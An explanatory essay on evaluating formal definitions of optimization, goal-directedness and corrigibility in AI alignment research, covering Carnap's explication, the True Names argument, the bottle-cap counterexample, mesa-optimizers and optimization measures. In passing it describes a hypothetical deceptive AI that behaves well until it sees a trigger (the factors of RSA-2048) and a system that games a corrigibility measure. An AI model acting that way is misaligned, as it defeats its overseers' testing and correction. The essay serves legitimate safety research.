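# Judging formal definitions of optimization, goal-directedness, agency, corrigibility and abstraction

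## What a formal definition is for, and the three tests it faces

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and its central questions are phrased in ordinary words. Researchers ask whether a trained neural network contains an "optimizer", how strongly a program's behaviour aims at an outcome (its goal-directedness), and whether a system would accept or assist correction and shutdown by its overseers without manipulating them (its corrigibility). For a long time the field had only verbal descriptions of these ideas. Some researchers now publish a mathematical condition or quantity as a paper's main result and propose that others use it instead of the word in technical work. Such a condition or quantity is a formal definition, and the informal idea behind it is its target concept.

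Definitions of this kind are hard to review. A referee can check a proof line by line or repeat an experiment, but a definition with flawless mathematics may still describe something other than its target. Philosophers faced this problem long before alignment researchers did, and later writers most often start from the account of it by Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher of science.

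### Stipulation and explication

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition stipulative if it gives a word a meaning without any commitment to how people used the word before. Such a definition may be useless, but it cannot be wrong. For example, anyone may stipulate that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, and no discovery about raimexes could overturn that definition. A descriptive definition, such as a philosopher's definition of "know", is meant to fit existing usage, so a mismatch counts against it.

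Carnap called what lies between the two "explication". An explication keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. In set theory, for example, mathematicians need ordered pairs, but the members of a set have no order. They therefore define the pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Under this definition, two pairs are identical exactly when their first components match and their second components match, which is the only fact about pairs that matters. The definition also implies that x is a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary idea of a pair. Mathematicians accept this because the definition gives them the property they need.

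Formal definitions in alignment are nearly always explications, even when their authors present them as stipulations. A researcher might define "corrigible" by an equation, prove that some design satisfies it, and conclude that people could safely correct the design. The last step relies on the old meaning of the word. If a critic then produces a system that satisfies the equation but fights its overseers, the researcher can answer that "corrigible" means whatever satisfies the equation, but then the proof no longer shows that people could safely correct the design.

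Philosophers also distinguish actual counterexamples from merely possible ones. As a definition of George Washington, "the first President of the United States" has no actual counterexample because it describes only him, but it has possible ones because someone else might have held the office first. For many everyday purposes, a definition only needs to avoid actual counterexamples. Alignment researchers mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet, so possible counterexamples matter a lot to them.

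### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap set out his method of explication most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) reconstructs it in two phases. The first is to clarify the target informally, for instance by describing cases where the word clearly applies and cases where it clearly does not. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, defined "true" as it occurs in "true sentence", not as it occurs in "true friend". The second phase is then to introduce the new concept, with explicit rules for its use.

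The first phase is easy to skip, and Carnap's work on confirmation shows the confusion that can result. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced the problem to two meanings of "confirm". In the first sense, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if H is now likely, meaning that the probability of H given E exceeds some threshold. In the second, E confirms H if H is likelier than before, meaning that the probability of H given E exceeds the probability of H alone. A medical test that raises the probability of a disease from one in a thousand to one in ten confirms the disease in the second sense but not, on any ordinary threshold, in the first. Some of Hempel's assumptions hold for one sense and some for the other, so separating the two senses removes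 the paradox.

For the second phase Carnap listed four criteria, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* treats as matters of degree:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: explicit rules fix the use of the new concept and connect it to a wider system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to state general laws or prove theorems.
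- Simplicity: between candidates that do equally well on the rest, the simpler one wins.

A definition can pass the similarity test even if it excludes some things the everyday concept covers. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded them, which Carnap labelled *piscis* and Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". They accepted the mismatch because the narrower concept supported more generalizations about the animals it covered. Carnap also thought that a target can have several adequate explications, each for its own purpose.

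Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict, because a new concept that yields discoveries the old one could not must differ from it somewhere. The British philosopher Peter Strawson had made a harsher version of this point against Carnap in 1963, saying that to replace a vague concept with an exact one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear once someone states them exactly. That reply may work in philosophy, but it helps little in alignment, because changing a definition does not remove the problem of whether a machine will resist its operators when they try to switch it off.

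### Fit, usability and robustness

Carnap's similarity requirement gives a reviewer the test of fit, which a definition passes if it classifies cases the way informed people already agree on. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe two ways to fail it. A definition overgenerates when it covers things outside the target, and undergenerates when it leaves out things inside. The extreme case of overgeneration is a vacuous definition, which everything satisfies, or which its user can make fit anything by a suitable choice of the parts left open. Suppose "has a goal" means only that a system's behaviour earns the top score under some scoring rule. A rock then has a goal, because one scoring rule gives full marks for lying still. A definition can be acceptable despite a misfit, as the whale example shows, but its author should explain what advantage the misfit brings.

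A definition passes the test of usability if later work can prove, compute or measure something with it. This test comes from Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness, for which he had laws and theorems in mind. In alignment, usability also has to include measurement on real systems, because a quantity that no one can estimate for a neural network with billions of parameters is little help for inspecting one.

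The other two criteria do less to separate good definitions from bad. Formal definitions are exact almost by construction. Simplicity only breaks ties.

The remaining test, robustness, has no direct counterpart in Carnap's list. A definition is robust if it keeps giving the right verdicts on cases built to break it, including cases that a system finds while optimizing against it. Zoologists defining *piscis* didn't need this test, because animals don't change their anatomy to fit a definition. But an AI system whose training rewards a high score on a formal measure of corrigibility may learn to satisfy the measure without being corrigible.

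Authors can help their reviewers by stating desiderata, the properties an acceptable definition should have, before they present the definition. Tarski did this for truth, requiring any acceptable definition to imply every sentence of the form "'snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Dutilh Novaes and Reck call it unsurprising that his definition passed, since he wrote the test himself. They do not object, because the requirement expresses the core of the concept and other people can see that it does. A desideratum that readers would accept only after seeing the definition deserves more suspicion.

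### The "True Name" standard

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued that alignment needs unusually good definitions. His essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) begins with a deliberately naive plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI system to produce the good ones. This plan can fail because people will sometimes label bad things as good, and the system will learn to produce things that merely look good. The system may also learn a different target that matches the labels during training but not elsewhere.

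Neither flaw is disastrous while the system is weak. Wentworth's argument relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people or machines optimize for it. He illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones, then switched to rewarding total weight and got lumps of steel. A powerful AI system would optimize its proxy much harder than any factory manager.

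Wentworth thinks some formulations can survive heavy optimization, and calls these "True Names", though many people conclude that every formula is an imperfect proxy that will eventually break. His example is a piece of secure electronics that might leak its internal signals by radio. The designers first require zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal signals, but an adversary still gets the secret by using more elaborate statistics. They then require zero mutual information, which is zero exactly when knowing one signal doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Now no adversary can extract the secret from the radio signal, because the signal carries no information about it.

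A toy version shows how a definition can pass two of the tests and fail the third. Let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio emit its square, Y = X². The average of X is 0, and so is the average of X times Y, so the correlation between X and Y is zero. Yet a listener who picks up a 0 knows the secret, and one who picks up a 1 knows it isn't 0. As a definition of "no leak", zero correlation fits the familiar cases, because a radio that copies the secret has a correlation of 1 with it and unrelated noise has none. It is also very usable, since any engineer can estimate a correlation from recordings. It fails on robustness, because correlation measures only linear association and the adversary can look for other kinds.

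One reader objected in the comments on the essay that no physical device achieves exactly zero mutual information, and that no finite set of recordings could establish it. If two unrelated fair coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, that record makes them look perfectly dependent. Wentworth answered the first point with a short proof. Suppose a proxy never differs from the true value by more than ε for any outcome. At the outcome with the highest proxy score, the true value is at most ε below that score. At the truly best outcome, the true value is at most ε above the proxy's score there. Maximizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε of true value. Small errors do little harm if they stay small everywhere, and Goodhart's law becomes a problem when a proxy is close to the true value in familiar cases but far from it elsewhere.

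On the second half, he replied that engineers can design for near-zero mutual information without a general method for measuring it, much as programmers avoid infinite loops without a general method for detecting them. This reply works well for equipment that people designed part by part, but it is weaker for a neural network, whose internal workings come from training.

Another reader found a gap in the example. Suppose the key is a single bit, the device's electricity use is high or low at random, and the radio emits a 1 when either the key is 1 or electricity use is high, but not both. The radio signal and the electricity meter each have zero mutual information with the key, but an adversary who reads both can recover it. A mathematically robust definition can still fail because of what it is applied to. Here the formula is sound, but the designers applied it to too few of the things the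 adversary could see.

Wentworth points out in the discussion that force, mass, charge and current were also once vague intuitions, and that people now have formulations and instruments for them that work almost everywhere. He asks readers to imagine searching for the True Name of force in 1665. The stretch of a spring gives a measure of force, and the main reason to trust it beyond the cases already tried is that force measured this way equals mass times acceleration in experiment after experiment. On this view, the evidence for a definition is largely its stable relations to other well-defined quantities. For mathematical concepts such as probability, proofs serve the same purpose as experiments do for force. The essay's matching "acid test" is to show, by proof and by experiment, that systems that satisfy the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

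One commenter accepted most of this but argued that Wentworth had misdescribed what makes a True Name good, because robustness under optimization is a consequence of having found the right formulation. Similarly, inertia makes an object hard to push, but "hard to push" does not define inertia. Wentworth agreed, and added that robustness might still be a sufficient condition. Reviewers can therefore place some trust in a definition that has survived attack, but its survival does not explain why it survived, and the next attack may be of a different kind. The acid test requires that explanation, and it draws on fit and usability as much as on robustness.

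Other readers doubted that everything has a True Name. One asked what the True Name of a crab is. Another observed that mainstream AI researchers talk of "agents" and "rewards" in their models without worrying whether the words fit, and still make progress. By the argument from Goodhart's law, such looseness probably does little damage as long as nobody exploits the gap between the word and the mathematics by optimizing hard.

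### Usability and popularity

A definition can be widely cited without being usable. About seventy posts and comments dated from March 2022 to June 2026 link to *Why Agent Foundations?*, including reading lists, guides for newcomers and the results of a forum vote. One reader wrote that the essay had moved them to take up the work. All this is evidence of influence, but none of it required anyone to prove, compute or measure anything. Evidence that a definition is usable would be a later theorem that has it among its premises, or an experiment that reports the quantity it defines for some system.

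The standard examples of success, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information, pass these tests easily. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, cites another, the definition of computation, which captured the phenomenon that engineers wanted to build. Other researchers dispute his view that the study of agents can get that far without new experiments.

### Shared mathematical tools

A handful of mathematical ideas recur in the definitions that alignment researchers propose.

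A *probability distribution* assigns each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. Its *entropy* measures how uncertain the outcome is. Entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome, and it is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is seldom surprising.

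*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution P departs from another, Q. For each outcome, take the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, weight it by P's probability, and add up:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With the nine-in-ten coin as P and the fair coin as Q, it is about 0.53 bits. With the coins exchanged it is about 0.74, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution of two signals from the one they would have if independent. For the leaky radio above, it is about 0.92 bits, out of the secret's 1.58 bits of entropy.

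A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, we usually weight each number by its probability and compare the totals, called *expected utilities*. If an apple has a utility of 10, a pear 4 and nothing 0, then a 50% chance of an apple and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 5, which is better than a certain pear. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what a system does in each situation, or the probability of each action. For example, a thermostat's policy might be "heat when the room is below 19 degrees, otherwise stay off".

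A *causal model* is a set of variables with arrows for direct causes, and rules for how each variable depends on its direct causes. For example, low air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so the model has one arrow from pressure to storms and another from pressure to the barometer. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, but not if they pushed the needle down by hand, because the reading then no longer depends on air pressure and the push doesn't affect the weather. Setting a variable in this way is an *intervention*. A causal model lets its user compute the effects of an intervention, which a table of correlations between readings and storms does not.

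## Defining an optimizer: the bottle-cap counterexample

An optimizer, loosely, is something that pushes towards outcomes that score well by some standard. Chess programs and shoppers comparing prices are both examples. Alignment researchers care about where the concept's boundaries lie because training might produce an optimizer that nobody asked for. In the 2018 blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan imagines a programmer who uses rewards to select a neural network that does well in some environment. Unknown to the programmer, the network picks actions by how they score on a different metric, which has so far matched the reward. When the two diverge, the network may bring about outcomes the programmer doesn't want. Filan wanted a definition of optimization that a person could check against the network's code without running it.

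### The counterfactual definition

The post criticizes a family of definitions that includes proposals by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or acted randomly.

A screw-on bottle cap satisfies this condition. It keeps in water that would evaporate or spill if the cap were missing, loose or full of holes. The cap makes a large difference to the amount of water in the bottle, so under the definition it is an optimizer of that amount. Yet the cap is only a rigid object, and whoever designed it did the optimizing earlier. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.

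Yudkowsky's version avoids the counterexample because it counts something as an optimizer only if no simpler description will do, and "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a bottle cap. Filan was uneasy about this because he thought a system that falls short of the optimum in complicated ways should still count as an optimizer, even if its source code makes those ways easy to predict.

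His second example, his own liver, doesn't depend on that dispute, because a liver has no simple description. If it vanished or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the balance further. His liver is therefore an excellent optimizer of his bank balance under the definition. A sensible description of the liver is that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion. The example adds a second complaint, that when a part of a larger system has many useful effects, the definition doesn't identify which of them, if any, is the part's purpose.

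One reader proposed repairing the definition by saying that caps and livers are merely "downstream" of real optimizers. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer hotels without it.

The definition also excludes some optimizers, as Filan noticed later in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had described people who seem responsible for an act even though a hidden backup would have made them do it anyway. Similarly, if a second chess program of equal strength is ready to take over from the first, removing the first doesn't change who wins. The definition therefore excludes the first program, even though it was searching for winning moves.

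### Requiring an internal search

Filan did not offer a replacement definition in 2018, but suggested that one should refer to a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses the bottle cap and gives a definition of this kind. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition because it doesn't search. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure for neural networks, is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network for ones with a better score. When training produces a network that meets the definition, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer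 and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

They considered inferring the objective from behaviour but saw that this would be vacuous, since even a brick perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a brick.

Evan Hubinger gave a further reason in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Suppose developers train networks on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. One network learns to reach the exit and another learns to reach the arrow. They behave identically in training and differ only when someone puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze. A third network might have no objective, only rules of thumb that work on small mazes. All three behave the same in training, so anyone predicting which one training will produce has to consider their internals.

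The 2019 paper attempts such a forecast with a toy model. An environment comes in N versions, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of P units of optimization, where one unit halves the set of candidates. It can spend f(x) units on building a network that does x units of searching whenever it runs. It spends the rest on tuning fixed habits, and has to divide that tuning among the N versions. The total optimization that each version receives is

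(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two versions, the total is highest when x is 1. With ten versions the best x is 5, and with twenty it is 10, which uses all of P. A more varied environment therefore gives more reason to build a network that searches. The paper acknowledges that the model makes questionable simplifications, but the model does use the definition, because the sum only makes sense if searching by the network and tuning by the training process are different things.

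The definition excludes many systems. According to the paper itself, plants are not optimizers, because they follow heuristics that evolution selected. Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the paper, argues that the definition covers only "selection", in which a process tries out many candidates and compares their scores. It leaves out "control", in which a system has only one attempt and adjusts its actions as it goes. Thermostats and plants are controllers, and Demski thinks guided missiles probably are too, if they steer by formula. A powerful controller could still be badly misaligned, though not by explicitly planning to betray anyone.

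Hubinger and his co-authors partly concede this in a footnote. They mainly worry about a system that pushes coherently towards something unsafe, and they write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, contained many heuristics and not much search. If so, the agents were not optimizers by this definition, despite visibly playing to win. Other critics doubted that humans would qualify, since no part of the brain seems to store an objective function that the rest maximizes. Hubinger counts humans as mesa-optimizers because they sometimes compare plans, but not as central examples.

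### Looking for a search inside a network

Applying the definition requires finding a search and an objective inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues say this would be hard, because people understand little of what happens inside neural networks and because there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer to check against. Their own wording is therefore more a careful description than a formal definition. When Filan asked in the interview how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea.

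Filan also tried the definition on a badly written program. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path through a maze, and its function "my_maximizer" actually finds the minimum, so the program returns the shortest path. Hubinger said that the program's objective is the negative of "my_utility", and that an inspector who could read the labels but not the implementation would get the objective backwards.

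Researchers found a serious candidate in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can never pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Nobody had built a planning routine into the network, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that it forms plans internally and that altering those plans changes its moves.

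Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They inspected all 96 and identified 59 that store routes. A high number on a square in a "right" channel means a box or the player will move right from there. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when the same was done to the other 37. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

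Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, and that this network is one. The network clearly does something like a search, but its objective is harder to identify. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, and the network tends to take short routes, yet its route channels contain nothing about length. It usually picks short routes because they join up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. So the preference for short routes shapes the network's choices but isn't explicitly represented in its plans. Even with the mechanism in view, someone who applies the 2019 wording strictly could say either that the network's objective is only to get boxes onto targets or that it isn't a full optimizer, because the definition doesn't decide between these readings.

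The same researchers say it is still unresolved whether language models contain such searches. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn a particular search algorithm through training if the data contain suitable worked steps. A network with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps for five layers and 129 for ten. Hubinger and his co-authors had wondered whether gradient descent could produce networks that search at all, and the theorem shows that it can in this setting. But the proof concerns one specified algorithm and doesn't need a general definition of an optimizer.

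*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, defines a mesa-optimizer as a model that performs an optimization by itself, for instance by planning, and omits the 2019 definition's requirement that the objective be explicitly represented. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governance, describes mesa-optimizers as pursuing objectives that diverge from the training goal. Under the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimizer's objective may diverge from that goal but doesn't have to. Both texts are evidence that the concept is popular, but neither uses the definition to examine a system.

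### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) returns to defining optimizers by their behaviour, using a system's response to disturbance instead of a comparison with what would happen if the system were missing. Flint considers a whole physical system, including the thing that changes and whatever changes it. A configuration is one possible arrangement of the system's parts. The system is an optimizing system if it tends to evolve into a small set of configurations (the target configuration set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and still tends to do so when disturbed along the way.

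Consider a program that uses gradient descent to find the lowest point of (x − 3)². The slope at x is 2(x − 3), and each step moves x against the slope. With a step size of 0.25, the new value is

x − 0.25 × 2(x − 3) = 3 + (x − 3)/2

so every step halves the distance to 3. Starting from 11, the program goes to 7, 5 and 4. Suppose someone now overwrites the 4 with −13. The program continues with −5, −1, 1 and 2, and ten steps after the interference it is within 0.02 of the answer. The target set is x = 3, and the basin consists of all the values of x that the program can store and work with. Flint's own example computes the square root of two in the same way. He points out that this is unusual for software, since most programs crash or give wrong answers if someone overwrites an important variable while they run.

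With a step size of 1, the same program replaces x with 6 − x and jumps between 11 and −5 forever. Its code still contains the objective and computes a slope at every step, but by Flint's definition it is not an optimizing system, because x doesn't approach 3.

The table compares Flint's definition with the internal-search definition. Verdicts marked "stated" come from a definition's own authors, and those marked "inferred" follow from their wording.

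| System | Optimizing system? | What happens after a disturbance | Internal search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Yes (stated) | The estimate converges again | Yes (stated) |
| Capped bottle of water | No (stated) | A molecule placed outside stays outside | No (stated) |
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly (stated) | The ball rolls back to the bottom | No (inferred) |
| Tree | Yes (stated) | Branches, or even a whole trunk, regrow | No (stated) |
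| Satellite in orbit | No (stated) | The satellite stays in its new orbit | No (inferred) |

Flint excludes the bottle for two reasons. First, the basin and the target set both consist of the configurations with all the water inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. Second, the water has no tendency to return once it is out. Flint excludes the satellite because a push permanently changes its orbit. Later in the essay, though, Flint contradicts this by giving a satellite as an example of a system that loops stably within its target set.

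Flint handles the liver differently, by rejecting the question of whether it is an optimizer. In his view, a person earning money and the economy together form an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. He compares asking whether the liver is the optimizer to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He recommends giving up the idea that every optimizing system contains an optimizer.

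### Whether the ball belongs

Flint's definition counts a ball rolling into a valley as an optimizer, but few people would call it one. The definition therefore does poorly on the first test, fit with ordinary usage, unless the misfit brings an advantage, as excluding whales from the fish did for zoologists.

Flint defends including the ball on the grounds that optimization comes in degrees. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. The ball with the robot recovers from many more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone, and there is no obvious point between them where optimization begins. The definition also connects optimization to dynamical systems theory, where a target set of this kind is called an attractor. A forum reviewer noted that this makes the clause about disturbances redundant, because a system that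 reaches the target from anywhere in the basin will also reach it after any disturbance that leaves it in the basin.

That is a reasonable bargain for a theory of how firmly a system holds to an outcome. It is a poor one for Filan's programmer, who wants a warning about dangerous networks and would get one for every object that settles. The same readers who praised Flint's essay supplied more such objects. For example, a metal bar that is hot at one end always evens out its temperature. To separate the bar from a worrying AI system, Flint needs a scale of strength, and his essay names the dimensions of such a scale without providing the numbers. (Attempts to count optimization in bits are a separate line of work.)

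### Objections from the choice of description

A more serious problem is that the verdict can depend on how someone describes the system. An employee of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted, imagined a bottle in a sealed room with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. All the water in the room eventually ends up in the bottle. This is an optimizing system if the basin includes every position in the room, but not if it includes only positions inside the bottle, as in Flint's treatment of the ordinary cap. The molecules behave the same way in both cases. She made a similar point about the satellite. Drag slowly pulls it down, so it is as good an optimizing system as the ball if the target is "scorched junk on the ground".

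An ordinary bottle cap still doesn't count as an optimizer with her wider basin, because it doesn't draw water in. Flint's answer to Filan still holds, but her objection shows that the definition needs a rule for choosing the basin.

The definition also needs a rule for comparing the sizes of the basin and the target. Another reader suggested adding dummy variables to the description of a system and having the system reset them all to zero at every step. The basin grows with every variable added while the target stays the same size, so any such system can look like an arbitrarily powerful optimizer, which comes close to making the definition vacuous. The metal bar shows the same difficulty without added variables. An even temperature is a tiny target among all possible temperature patterns, but nearly all arrangements of the bar's atoms with the same energy have an almost even temperature,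 so if we count arrangements, the target is hardly smaller than the basin. Flint uses this second way of counting when he argues that the universe drifting towards disorder is not an optimizing system, or at most an extremely weak one.

For infinite sets, "smaller" can lose its ordinary meaning. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* describes a square-root program that ends up somewhere in a short interval around the answer. In the standard mathematical sense, that interval contains as many numbers as the whole positive line the program started from. Comparing lengths would fix this example, but someone would then have to choose a measure of size for every other system.

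Readers also found apparent optimizers that the definition leaves out:

- A program can minimize (x − 3)² by algebra, setting the slope 2(x − 3) to zero and solving. It has no running estimate to disturb. A defender replied that the computer's memory still moves from arbitrary contents to the answer, which saves the verdict but makes it rather uninteresting.
- An agent that wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, because it would always prefer to go faster.
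- A highly capable AI might want only to keep a chess set in its present position, and not care about it once someone has disturbed it. Its basin and target are identical, as with the bottle cap.

Several readers would replace the target set with a utility function that the system tends to increase. This would handle the traveller and probably the chess guardian, but it would again raise the question of whose utility function to use, and it would again let a brick count as perfectly optimizing for being a brick.

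### Behaviour or internals

One commenter on *Selection vs Control* held that the two approaches differ only in strictness, with internal search as a special case of Flint's broader category. Another disagreed, because a search takes place inside the system's model of the world. If the model is wrong, the system can search very hard for good plans without reliably affecting anything outside itself. The first commenter answered that the program's own memory still converges on a result. That is true of searches that finish, but the target is then a state of the computer, and people who worry about AI are mostly interested in effects outside the computer.

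The definitions also differ in what an inspector needs to apply them. An inspector can apply Flint's to a system that nobody understands, by disturbing it and watching what happens. But Filan wanted a verdict before anyone ran the system, and a finite number of disturbances can miss the one that matters. In his interview, Hubinger gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A deceptive system could behave as its trainers wish until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and then pursue its own objective. Trainers who can't factor the number can't include this disturbance in their tests. Someone using an internal definition could in principle detect such a system, but only with tools good enough to find the hidden condition. Several research teams took years to understand the Sokoban network, even though it plays a single game.

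Later work has kept parts of both definitions. *Optimization*, by the agent-theory research group Dovetail, defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states, so the definition no longer needs a target set. It keeps two of Flint's measures, robustness (the range of disturbances a system can absorb) and retargetability (how easily a small change gives the system a different target). Changing a few bits in a robot's memory can make it pursue a different target, whereas no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place. But *Optimization* also restores the word "optimizer" for a region of the system to which one can attribute the optimization, a division that Flint wanted to drop.

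In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that avoids his counterexamples and that people could check without running the system. *Defining optimization*, a page of Dovetail's wiki, also reports no accepted formal definition as of March 2026 and calls finding one a core research problem. The group is willing to accept that simple attractors such as the ball count as optimizers, though it treats agents as the more interesting class. It still lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases. It also thinks a correct definition might be impossible to apply directly to real systems, and is looking separately for practical approximate methods.

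## Measuring how much optimization took place

Flint's definition covers a ball rolling into a valley as well as a robot that carries the ball there, so it needs a scale of strength to tell them apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, had proposed such a scale twelve years earlier in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It takes two inputs. One is a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a default distribution, which gives each outcome's probability if no optimization takes place. The optimization power of an outcome x, in bits, is then

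−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the default probability. With eight equally likely outcomes, two are at least as good as the second best, so achieving the second best takes −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result takes about 20 bits.

Anyone who chooses the ranking after seeing the outcome can make any outcome score highly on this measure. Whatever sequence thirty coin flips produce, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, and the measure would give 30 bits of optimization. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires that assuming a mind shorten the total description of events, including the description of what the mind wants. Specifying one sequence of thirty flips takes 30 bits, so claiming that a mind wanted it doesn't make the description any shorter.

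Yudkowsky also treated a high score as evidence that an optimizer was at work. One reader replied that whether it is evidence depends on what an optimizer would have achieved. If any optimizer present would have scored at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that none was at work, even though the chance of doing as well without one was only 1 in 1,024.

Yudkowsky offered the measure as an ideal, like exact probabilistic reasoning, that practical methods could approximate. He did not expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems.

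### The analogy with Shannon's theory of information

"Information" was also a vague word until Claude Shannon gave it a measure in the 1940s. He listed a few properties that a measure should have and proved that only one formula has them.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the information in an event depends only on its probability, that rarer events carry more information, and that the amounts for independent events add up. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2 and a fair die lands on six with probability 1/6, so both happen with probability 1/12. The information in an event of probability 1/12 must then equal the amount for 1/2 plus the amount for 1/6. Only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition for all probabilities, so the formula has to be log(1/p), and only the unit is left to choose.

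*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) set out to find something similar for optimization. Yudkowsky's measure was the obvious starting point, but it uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes seems like more of an achievement if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The post therefore looked for a measure based on utility functions.

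The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we double all of an agent's utilities or add 10 to each, the agent still makes the same choices, even between gambles, so a measure of optimization shouldn't change either.

Two existing proposals fail this requirement. John Wentworth showed how to restate maximizing expected utility as minimizing a description length in bits. But in his version each extra unit of utility is one extra bit, so doubling the utilities doubles the bits. In 2012, Alex Altair tentatively suggested a measure that, adapted to this setting, divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the default's expected utility. This measure changes when we add 10 to every utility.

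A third attempt, by the post itself, measures every utility from the worst outcome upwards. It replaces Yudkowsky's share of probability with the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as x. This handles doubling and adding, but an impossible outcome can change the score. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The best one supplies 4/7 of the total, which gives 0.81 bits. If we now invent a fourth outcome that is terrible but has zero probability, the score rises towards 1.58 bits as the invented outcome gets worse. (The post gives the direction as downwards, but its formula pushes the score up to Yudkowsky's.)

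### Seven desiderata

The sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), stated its desiderata before judging any more candidates. It scores an action by comparing the default distribution with the distribution over outcomes that the action brings about, which can be called the result. Six of the desiderata are formal:

- Continuity: small changes in the default, the result or the utilities never make the score jump.
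- Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Invariance under translation: adding the same number to all the utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: a result with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
- Strict monotonicity: a result with a higher expected utility scores higher.
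- Convex-linearity: a coin flip between two results scores the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.

Convex-linearity comes from an analogy with Shannon entropy, which is the average information of single outcomes. A convex-linear measure of optimization is likewise an average over single outcomes.

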